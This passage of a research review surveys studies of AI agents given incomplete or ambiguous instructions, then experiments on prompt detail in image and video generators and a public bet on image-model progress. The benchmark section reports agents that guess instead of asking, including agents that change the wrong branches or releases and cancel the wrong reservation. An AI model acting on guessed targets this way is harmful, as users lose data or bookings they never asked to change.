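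When all three kinds of detail were missing, the agents showed no sign of recognizing it in 48 to 93 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of runs, and the other two agents did so in at most 2 percent. Agents that noticed the problem more often stated an assumption and carried on than asked for clarification.

In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more coverage than runs in which it showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the two groups contain different questions, which is a more plausible explanation than that stating an assumption does harm. An agent may guess correctly without noticing a mild gap, while the gaps it notices tend to be those that leave the user's intention most uncertain. Researchers would have to compare both responses on the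 same questions to learn whether stating an assumption helps or hurts.

### What agents gain by asking

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated user who knew the missing details and answered only questions about them. They made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks, choosing tasks that models could usually complete at least partly when given full instructions. In an earlier study of coding agents, *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that interaction improved performance on incomplete instructions by up to 74 percent.

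Pu and colleagues found large differences between models. On software repair tasks with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 solved 69 percent in at least one of three tries, and 91 percent when it could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 percent either way. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 percent of its runs, and Sonnet in 11 percent.

The 22-point gain may be overstated. Without the user, GPT-5.2 failed all 31 versions that the researchers had classed as impossible without the missing detail, and solved the other 69. This clean split suggests that they sorted the versions by GPT-5.2's own results. If so, some of those failures were bad luck, and GPT-5.2 would have succeeded on another attempt whether or not it asked a question. Sonnet solved 45 percent of the same 31 versions without help.

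Despite that result, Sonnet could use answers on a benchmark of tasks with many online tools. It asked questions in 73 percent of runs, and its success rate rose from 39 to 71 percent. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points. How often Sonnet asked depended partly on what the researchers told it about the user. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive.

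Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared ambiguous instructions with incomplete ones. They ran 48 tasks with every pairing of five models and four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its input). In one task, the full instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location. In all versions, the agent succeeds only if it submits the line count.

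| Goal | Success | Runs that asked | Estimated success with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |

A missing goal looks worse than an ambiguous one, but nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that asked with the average success $F$ of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. If $C$ is 1 for a run that asked and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 for a success, the new score is

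$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

This reverses the order. When the goal was missing, the agent asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs. Of those runs, 95.2 percent had failed, and the matching tasks with full instructions succeeded 80.3 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a gain of about 24 points, compared with fewer than 7 for an ambiguous goal. An agent with no goal can detect that it needs one, but an ambiguous goal such as "a suitable summary" looks like an instruction it can follow.

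The estimate is generous because it assumes that every question would recover all the missing information and that the agent would then work as well as if it had known from the start. In the tests with a simulated user, most models did not return to their original performance. The reversal applies only to goals. When the instruction left out context, such as which data source to use, a missing detail was still worse than an ambiguous one after the correction.

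When the instructions omitted the restrictions on what agents could open, the agents asked about them in only 4.9 percent of runs. No run counted as a success, although the agents finished the work in 77.5 percent. The zero success rate is less alarming than it looks because, in the scheduling task that Huang and colleagues print in full, the version without the rule encouraged the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, but the scoring counted opening that material as a violation.

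### Acting on the wrong thing

Agents can do the most damage when they mistake the target of an instruction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify the target, and how much harm a mistake could do. The files and tools stay the same. The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness on the 2,208 prompts and checked what the agents had changed.

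Vagueness about the target had the largest effect. When the instruction named the target uniquely, the agent touched something it shouldn't have in 9.6 percent of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that share rose to 75.1 percent. The share in which it did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9 to 8.6 percent. An agent could fail this often even if it understood what a branch or a release is, because guessing among four equally plausible candidates would be wrong 75 percent of the time.

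The agents asked questions more often as the target became less certain, but a vaguer intended action did not consistently make them ask more. Ji and colleagues suggest that an uncertain target raises an obvious question (which of these branches?), while a vague intention gives the agent nothing specific to ask about. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect shared or live systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent).

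The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which are neither the largest nor the latest, and they ran without the confirmation steps that many users leave on. Zhao and colleagues tested newer models on requests like the one about Sophia Silva. Two records matched each request, and the researchers varied what the search revealed. The table shows how often the agent went ahead.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents, average | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
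|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record only | 79% | 93–100% |

When the count was two, the newest models always opened the second record and then took no action. Earlier agents often cancelled the reservation they were viewing.

The last row is no fault of the models. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every permitted lookup returns the same results whether one record exists or two, then

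$$P(\text{acts before asking} \mid \text{one record}) = P(\text{acts before asking} \mid \text{two records})$$

The proof's only premise is that an agent's behaviour depends on what it has seen. A more cautious agent would ask more often in both situations, but no agent could ask only when a second record exists. A search tool that shows or counts every match would fix this.

### Recognizing a gap without asking about it

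An agent that doesn't ask for clarification may have missed the problem, or it may be able to recognize the problem but not act on it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which people had labelled ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When the models were given the same questions to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5 percent of the time. They asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

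Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful, which does little to encourage a model to point out a gap. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. The evidence that models recognize ambiguity is also weaker than the paper's title suggests, because most models called many clear questions ambiguous too. A model that called every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones. The prompt for the other half of the experiment asked for a direct answer, which may have discouraged models from asking questions. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

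Tests of agents show a similar gap. Most of the earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested could report the count of two when asked about it separately, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, opened the second record in under 10 percent of runs at low reasoning effort and in over 90 percent at high effort. Behavior also depends on the harness. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini asked the user in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5 percent in the OpenCode harness.

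Training can make models more likely to ask for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. Models asked about it in fewer than 11 percent of those cases, with no clear improvement in larger models. After training that rewarded useful questions, a model of moderate size asked about more than 88 percent of vague queries, without asking too often when queries were complete. Performance on complete queries matters because an agent could reach a high rate by questioning everything. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that models trained with different methods can ask at similar rates but differ substantially in how well they distinguish cases that need a question from those that don't.

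Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* found that models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but tended to underestimate how many more facts they needed.

### Inferring intent and understanding concepts

These tests measure how well an agent works out what a particular person wants. Agents do this well when the usual interpretation is the right one or when the task contains a clue. For example, Pu and colleagues deleted from a payroll task the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the remaining text still asked for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column. Agents do badly when several interpretations are plausible, and they often choose one without saying so.

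A better grasp of concepts would not solve most of these cases. Someone who knows everything about airline reservations still can't tell which Sophia Silva the user means, and knowing about files and summaries wouldn't get an agent from "a suitable summary" to a line count. The large effects of changing the reasoning effort or harness, or of mentioning that the user is busy, also suggest that working habits matter, since none of these changes teaches the model anything about reservations or software.

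Subject knowledge helps an agent identify which missing details matter. An agent must have learned that treatment depends on where a patient is bleeding before it can recognize that a question about bleeding is incomplete. But DR Tulu had covered tonsillectomy well when the question mentioned it, so a lack of knowledge about the operation doesn't explain its broader answer.

An agent's errors are more relevant to its understanding when the instruction uniquely identifies the target, because the user has then supplied the fact the agent needs. Even these errors are hard to interpret in UnderSpecBench, because the 9.6 percent figure includes prompts that were vague about the intended action. The tasks also involve ordinary combinations, such as a payroll and a spreadsheet, so success would not show that a model can combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way.

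## Image and video experiments that add detail to a prompt

People have advised each other to write longer picture prompts since at least 2021, though the extra words often had little to do with the scene. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) cites a tip that pictures improve dramatically if the prompt includes "unreal engine", the name of software for making video games. Midjourney users' prompts also grew longer as they kept trying, and a rising share of the words were what *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) calls "magic words", which add no content. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) instead builds up a scene step by step, starting with a sloth and a van, adding elements, and rephrasing the prompt when none of the pictures comes out right.

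### Longer captions and automatic rewriting

For DALL-E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI changed both the captions in the training data and the prompts that reached the generator. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, suspected that generators followed prompts badly because their training captions were poor. People who caption a photograph tend to name its main subject and leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen or the colours and positions of objects. Some captions from the web don't describe the picture at all. One photograph of a bathtub, for example, came with text from a plumbing shop's website.

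The researchers trained a captioning model to describe each picture, then trained three identical generators on the same pictures. One used only the original captions. For the other two, 95 percent of the captions were machine-written, short for one and long for the other. Images from both matched the original captions slightly better than the first generator's images did, and matched long captions markedly better. Only the captions differed, so this is good evidence that some earlier failures came from the training text and not from the type of network. Even the short machine-written captions helped, so accuracy probably mattered as well as length.

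A generator trained mostly on long captions has had few short ones to learn from. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 expand the user's prompt into a description of 15 to 80 words. Betker and colleagues tested this on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, and used a vision-language model to evaluate the pictures.

| Generator | Correct with the original prompt | Correct with the expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
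| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

DALL-E 3 gained the most, as one would expect if training on long captions helps a generator use the extra words. But it differed from the other two in many other ways, so the captions may not explain the gain. The judge compared each picture with the original prompt and had instructions to ignore objects that the prompt didn't mention, so GPT-4 could invent details without lowering the score.

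Some of the gain comes from GPT-4 rather than the image generator. One DrawBench prompt describes a small boat, with misspellings that make it hard to read. GPT-4 corrected the spelling and added a calm lake, warm sunlight and birds. Another prompt describes someone paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. GPT-4 turned this into a customer holding a gigantic coin while the cashier hands over a tiny pizza, which left the generator much less to interpret.

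Baum and Villasenor (2024) report in *Rendering misrepresentation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, that when they typed "generate a banana", the system expanded the request into a description of a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana with a vibrant yellow colour and a glossy texture, on a white background. The language model added all of these details, including the colour, which people seldom mention in a caption.

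The language model that rewrites a prompt and the image generator that receives it can each add defaults. Baum and Villasenor requested 20 pictures of "a successful person". A typical rewritten prompt put the person in a tailored suit in a modern office with a view of the skyline. None of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet every picture appeared to show a young white man. The suit and office came at least partly from the language model, while the man's apparent age, gender and ethnicity came from the image generator.

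Later rewriting systems had more specific aims. *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2024) describes a language model that repeatedly revises a prompt, guided by a score for how well the pictures match the user's request. *POET* (2025) describes a system that expands prompts to make the pictures more varied. The paper warns that adding attributes indiscriminately could produce pictures that no longer resemble what the user asked for.

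### How much users gain by changing their prompts

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much people benefit from adapting their prompts to a better model. They ran the experiment in December 2023, so the models it tested are now old. Each of 1,893 participants saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. The best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of a $4 payment.

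The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting the prompts. Participants didn't know which system they had or that it might change their words. In the plain DALL-E 3 group, a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged greatly reduced the rewriting but didn't stop it completely. The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, measured as the cosine similarity between image embeddings.

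Users of plain DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than users of DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24 percent longer. The share of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. Let $Q(m, p)$ be the average score when DALL-E $m$ receives prompts written by users of DALL-E $p$. The total gain then splits into two parts:

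$$\underbrace{Q(3,3) - Q(2,2)}_{0.0164} \;=\; \underbrace{Q(3,2) - Q(2,2)}_{0.0084} \;+\; \underbrace{Q(3,3) - Q(3,2)}_{0.0079}$$

Switching to the new model while keeping the old prompts accounts for 51 percent of the gain, and changing the prompts accounts for the rest. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

The split between model and prompts depends on which change is counted first. When DALL-E 2 received the prompts written for DALL-E 3, its score rose by only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. If the prompt change is counted first, the prompts contribute about 12 percent of the gain and the model about 88 percent. The researchers counted the model change first, which suits their practical question of what people lose if they upgrade the model but keep their old prompts. But the longer prompts helped only when the model could use the extra information.

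Automatic rewriting removed 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage (95 percent confidence interval, 40 to 76 percent). Rewriting by GPT-4 helped on DrawBench because the task was different. An invented object does no harm there, but it is usually a mistake when the user wants to match a particular picture. Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the prompt's meaning. GPT-4 did not have the target image as input, so its additions were guesses about what the user had left out.

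### Three roles of added detail

These results are easier to understand once one separates what the added words do:

- **Selection:** The detail picks out something the generator can already draw, as when a user asks for a red refrigerator.
- **Inference:** The detail states a consequence that the generator did not draw from the prompt, as when "bare branches" fixed the picture of a cherry tree in winter.
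- **A new relation:** The detail connects objects, as when a zebra pulls a sled. The generator then has to give each object the right role.

Details that narrow the choice among acceptable pictures should make the results less varied without making the request much harder. Stating something the generator would otherwise have to infer makes the request easier, while adding a relation between objects gives it another way to fail. A long prompt often includes all three kinds of detail, so its length alone is a poor guide to whether the picture will improve.

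### Detail as selection

Metzer and colleagues measured how much selection narrows the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the model's distribution of pictures for a prompt, without extra guidance, with its distribution for no prompt at all:

$$V(c) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid c)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

If a prompt keeps some of the possible pictures and rules out the rest, the share it keeps is $e^{-V}$. The measured $V$ was 4.0 for "a photo of an animal", 6.0 for "a dog" and 11.3 for "a golden retriever". Going from an animal to a dog therefore cut the share by a factor of about $e^2$, or 7.4. In COCO, 23,989 photographs contain an animal and 5,240 have a caption that mentions a dog, a ratio of 4.6.

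In this case, the model's output narrowed somewhat more than the set of matching photographs, but the two measures were closely related across 41 prompts. The fitted line had a slope of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that each detail narrowed both by the same factor. Individual prompts could still be far from the line.

Newer generators show the same trend. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that pictures vary much less as prompts become more complex, though they still match the prompts. Some of that loss of variety is intended, because the user's added details rule out some pictures.

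Yet using many different detailed prompts can increase variety. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, used 13 open generators to make 500 pictures each of 200 kinds of object, with only the object's name as the prompt. The researchers trained a separate image classifier on each generator's pictures, then tested it on real photographs and, as a check, on new pictures from the same generator.

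| Source of training pictures | Release | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised nearly all new pictures from that generator but failed on about nine in ten real photographs. The generator evidently drew each kind of object with too little variety to prepare the classifier for real photographs. The decline over time is uneven, though, and the researchers used the same low guidance setting for every generator, which may have suited some better than others.

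Adamkiewicz and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-nano describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and used these descriptions as prompts. With these prompts, the newer generators produced much more useful training pictures, which covered more of the range found in real photographs. The descriptions improved shapes and layout but did little for textures and other fine detail, so the remaining weakness there seems to have little to do with the prompt.

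This experiment changed both the length and the variety of the prompts, replacing one short prompt per kind of object with 500 different long ones. When the researchers used only 100 descriptions per kind and generated five pictures from each, the newer generators that had benefited most from descriptions did worse, so part of the benefit came from the variety. A single long prompt would probably have produced another narrow set of pictures. The result is also a best case, because the descriptions came from the photographs that the generated pictures were supposed to replace.

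### Landmarks in video

A landmark's name already narrows down what a video should show, because it refers to one particular place. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, used this to study knowledge of tourist attractions in Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. For each of 50 attractions, they compared a video from a one-sentence prompt with one from a prompt of several sentences. GPT-5.1 wrote both prompts from the same real photograph, and the researchers compared five frames of each four-second video with that photograph.

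| Measure | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of overall structure | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Match of local details | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Score from a vision-language model (0 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.78 |

The detailed prompts did better on every measure, but the gains were small to moderate. Liu and Zhang conclude that detail helps the model express its knowledge without fundamentally changing it. A prompt can't change what a model learned in training, so the more informative result is that the short prompts made the videos only somewhat worse. The videos still contained errors even when the prompt described the building.

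The gain in the knowledge the model expressed may be even smaller. The detailed prompts specified the camera position and lighting of the reference photograph, and matching those can make a video more similar to the photograph without making the landmark more accurate. But if Sora 2 automatically expands short prompts, the two conditions differed less than they appear to, and the experiment would understate the benefit of detail.

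### Asking for detail without supplying any

Users can request a richer picture with phrases such as "ultra detailed" without specifying what it should contain. In *Flat Features, Detailed Images?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the phrases that worked best with different generators. They measured detail as the share of a picture's variation that occurs over very short distances, such as fine texture or sharp edges. "Ultra detailed" increased this measure in FLUX.2 and decreased it in Z-Image. The best phrases depended more on the generator than on the scene. Two to four phrases were enough, and longer lists could reduce detail.

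Yu and colleagues also looked at what these phrases do inside six generators. The network represents each patch of a picture as a list of numbers $q_1, \dots, q_D$. They squared the numbers and divided by the total to get shares, then calculated the entropy of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{q_i^2}{\sum_j q_j^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is higher when the shares are more even. If four shares change from 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent to 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, the first share is still the largest, but the entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.33.

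In five of the six generators, adding detail phrases raised the total entropy for more than 94 percent of prompts and mostly preserved the order of the values. Adding descriptions of the content or overall style raised it for only 38 to 67 percent of prompts, depending on the generator. The comparison somewhat favours the detail phrases, because the researchers had selected them for each generator by their visible effect.

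The next experiment is more convincing because it changed the model's internal numbers directly and kept the prompt the same. At the strongest setting reported for FLUX.2 Klein 9B, evening out the shares increased edge strength by 39 percent, while the prompt-matching score hardly changed. Fine detail can therefore work much like a rendering setting, so a richer picture after "ultra detailed" doesn't show that the generator has understood more about the scene.

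### Detail as a new relation

Relations between objects are harder to generate, and training on long captions didn't make DALL-E 3 reliable at them. Betker and colleagues report that it had trouble with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". They attribute this to their captioning model, which was unreliable about where objects were, so the generator learned from faulty descriptions. One of their examples of common failures is a long, vivid prompt in which a horse rides an astronaut. The prompt states the unusual relation plainly, so missing information can't explain the failure.

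Metzer and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2 Klein 4B six prompts for a scene that becomes stranger with each added clause. The first prompt is "a photo of a zebra in a snowy forest". The second adds pilot goggles, and the third has the zebra pull a wooden sled. The fourth puts a flamingo on the sled, the fifth gives it a lantern, and the sixth makes both animals out of gold.

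The researchers measured how much guidance improved the match to each prompt for a given amount of change from the unguided pictures. Adding detail did not have the same effect in every model. In FLUX.2, longer prompts generally gained more from guidance. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gain mostly fell as details were added after the goggles. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the prompt that added goggles gained the most, and the longer prompts had similar results.

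A large gain from guidance doesn't mean the picture is correct, because each prompt has its own starting point. The pictures show the errors more clearly. Stable Diffusion 1.5 left out several requested details, including the lantern and the gold. FLUX.2 often drew both the zebra and the sled but put the zebra on the sled instead of having it pull the sled. Adding the sled also lowered FLUX.2's gain compared with the goggles prompt, although the general trend in that model was upward.

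The misplaced zebra differs from a missing lantern because all the requested objects are there and only their relation is wrong. The generator could have failed to assign the roles, or it could have a strong tendency to put things on sleds. A follow-up prompt could describe the harness, the rope and the zebra's position in front of the sled. If that fixed the picture, the generator could draw the arrangement but did not produce it from the word "pulling" alone. Metzer and colleagues did not try this, and a single chain of prompts can't show how often such errors occur.

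## Case reports: a public bet and other scenes that image models got wrong

Scott Alexander and Vitor made their bet about scenes like the one with the zebra and the sled, where a generator has to give every object the right role. In June 2022 they agreed on a stake of $100 and five prompts:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
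- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

On June 1, 2025, the image generator Alexander judged best would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one picture was right in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. Robots could replace people in the pictures, because some generators of the time refused to draw people.

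DALL-E 2 got none of the five prompts right. Alexander recalls on Astral Codex Ten that most of its pictures contained the right objects but put them in whatever arrangement was most plausible, so the lipstick went on the astronaut rather than the fox. English grammar barely allows that reading of "holding a fox wearing lipstick", and few people would choose it. One picture merged the fox and the astronaut into a single creature.

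| Date | Generator | Judge | Scenes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Surge, a data-labelling company | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | Alexander, unofficially | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 of 5 |

The September 2022 score was disputed. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander credited Imagen with the cat, llama and basketball scenes. Surge's evaluators accepted only the cat. They thought the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the basketball was more orange than red, and the robot barely looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim. In January 2024, DALL-E 3 drew one fox with lipstick, but the astronaut wasn't quite holding it, and Surge ruled against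 that scene too.

GPT-4o produced all five scenes on the first try. Gwern agreed that the images looked correct and that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander would have won with the other four scenes alone.

Alexander gives May 2025 as the model's release date, but OpenAI announced it on March 25 in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) and began offering it to ChatGPT users that day. The winning generator was available more than two months before the deadline.

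### How much a best-of-ten score can show

After Alexander first claimed victory, Marcus objected in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022) that five home-made prompts were far too few, that no student gets ten tries at each exam question, and that Alexander had tried several generators and reported a win for the best one. Alexander replied that the result was only "some evidence" and agreed that Marcus had a point about how confident anyone should be after five examples.

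The ten tries matter a great deal. If a generator has a chance $p$ of getting a scene right in one picture, and the pictures are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$q = 1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

With $p = 0.1$, $q$ is 65 percent. A generator with that success rate on all five prompts would get three or more right about 77 percent of the time, so it could win the bet even if nine in ten of its pictures were wrong.

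The same leniency makes a failure more informative. If DALL-E 2 had a one in ten chance of getting each picture right, all fifty would have been wrong only about 0.5 percent of the time, so its score of zero is good evidence that it was very bad at these scenes. GPT-4o's five first-try successes are much stronger evidence than a best-of-ten win, but a generator that was right only 55 percent of the time would still get five in a row right about once in twenty attempts.

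Marcus also compared the score to coin flips, pointing out that five heads in a row don't prove that a penny is rigged. That comparison is too harsh, because a penny lands heads half the time by luck, while an image model would hardly ever put lipstick on a fox by luck. Three correct scenes would have shown progress over DALL-E 2, but they would have been much weaker evidence of how Imagen handled such prompts in general.

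The choice of prompts can also change the result. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the model fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and generated ten pictures for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, and none produced ten. So by the bet's standard, DALL-E 2 did better on its critics' prompts than on Alexander's.

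### A harder fox

After winning, Alexander asked GPT-4o for a more crowded scene, in which a fox in lipstick holds a red basketball under one arm and reads a newspaper with a headline about the bet, while a raven with a key in its mouth sits on the fox's shoulder. GPT-4o still couldn't get it quite right.

Alexander suspects something like a limit on working memory, as if a person had to draw the prompt after hearing it once. He admits that he can't prove this and that the model can access the prompt throughout. The idea comes from arithmetic, where models could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones. He expected the problem to go away once a system could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

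Longer prompts might fail more often simply because they contain more relations to get right. Suppose a generator gets each relation in a scene right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The fox in the bet involves two relations (the astronaut holds it and it wears lipstick), so the picture would be right 81 percent of the time. The harder prompt has about six, which lowers the figure to 53 percent even without a memory limit. Alexander's idea also implies that each relation becomes less reliable as the prompt gets longer. Yang and colleagues found such a decline for written requirements, but one failed picture of a fox isn't enough to establish it.

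The number of objects doesn't seem to be the obstacle, if OpenAI's description is right. The harder prompt names only six objects, and OpenAI said GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20, compared with 5 to 8 for other systems.

OpenAI's 2026 image system reasons before it draws, a step toward the planning Alexander had in mind. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that the system took first place on the Image Arena leaderboard by 242 points, the largest lead recorded there. But the leaderboard ranks pictures by preference, and reasoning before drawing is different from stopping halfway to check the result.

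### A horse riding an astronaut

The best-known argument from a single failure came a few weeks before the bet. OpenAI had promoted DALL-E 2 with a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, and Google's Imagen drew that scene even better. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus pointed out that when someone asked Imagen for a horse riding an astronaut, none of its four images showed the horse as the rider.

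Defenders of the technology suggested that the training pictures or their captions were to blame, or that Imagen had shown common sense by ignoring an absurd request. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, found that small changes to the wording helped. When the prompt put the horse "on shoulders of" an astronaut, nearly all the pictures were right.

Marcus argued that because Imagen could draw the scene, its failure had to come from how it connected language to pictures. If a system can draw something when asked one way but not when asked in another sensible way, it's hard to claim that it understands the second request. Marcus thought this also cast doubt on the original success, since a system that only matched keywords would put the astronaut on the horse whichever noun came first.

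The first half of the argument is strong, because the rewording does show that Imagen was able to draw the scene. But Marcus also said that only a lack of understanding could explain the failure, and that doesn't follow. "On shoulders of" adds information about posture that "riding" leaves out. A generator might be only weakly sensitive to word order and have a strong habit of putting riders on horses, in which case the extra words could be enough to change the image. Marcus rejected the idea that such a habit was hard to overcome, but a habit that three extra words can overcome may still determine the image when those words are missing.

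Marcus acknowledged that his evidence was limited because Google had not given him access to the system. He relied on examples from Google's paper and from people who had access.

Marcus's *It's like déjà vu all over again* reports the same failure in a later test of DALL-E 3. The test added a bowl of cherries to the scene to avoid repeating a prompt that had become famous. None of the pictures showed a horse riding an astronaut. Google's Gemini did produce one, but only after several rounds of correction and in one picture out of three.

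By April 2026 the scene had become easy enough to extend. Willison (2026) posted a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The model also added a police car and a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", neither of which was in the prompt. The prompt did mention that the animals and the astronaut balance on top of each other, a hint about posture much like Neyshabur's, but the model still had to infer the order of the stack from who rides whom. This is one picture that somebody liked enough to share, so it shows that the model can draw the scene, but not how often it succeeds.

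Results also improved for less famous prompts. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, repeated 17 old requests with GPT-4o, allowing two corrections for each. Eleven had failed under the same rules in November 2024, and only four of those failed in July 2025. GPT-4o could draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. When asked for an airplane with eagle's wings, it kept the ordinary wings as well, even after Davis pointed out the mistake. Davis found very substantial improvement overall, and because he is a longtime co-author of Marcus's, enthusiasm for the technology is unlikely to explain that finding.

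Whether some of the remaining images count as failures depends on who judges them. Davis asked for a coffee cup with many holes and objected that the coffee in the picture would run out. The prompt had not asked for coffee in the cup, or for a cup that could hold it.

### The full wine glass

Image generators were also notorious for showing too little wine in a glass. The usual explanation is that photographs nearly always show a wine glass about a third full. A contributor to *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, added that people do fill mugs to the top, and recommended asking for a mug instead. Changing only the vessel in the request would test the explanation, but the contributor gave no counts.

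The request in the thread's title, for "a full glass of wine", is partly underspecified, because most restaurant customers who order one mean an ordinary serving, with the glass a third full. If the request is for a glass "filled to the brim", a picture of an ordinary serving clearly fails to follow the prompt.

GPT-4o seems to have overcome this default. Soon after its release, Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation tool is impressive* (2025) reported that a Reddit user had generated an image of a glass filled to the brim, and a later reply in *Why Can’t ChatGPT* described the problem as solved. Both reports are weak evidence, because neither source gives a success rate.

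The test was still in use in 2026. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks* includes a prompt that describes the level both as "filled to the brim" and as level with the rim. Users compare the pictures by eye. Plushcap's *OpenRouter image benchmarks* reports 39 generators. None of these reports compares "full" with "to the brim" on the same generator, so they don't show how much the phrase still matters.

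### Clocks at ten past ten

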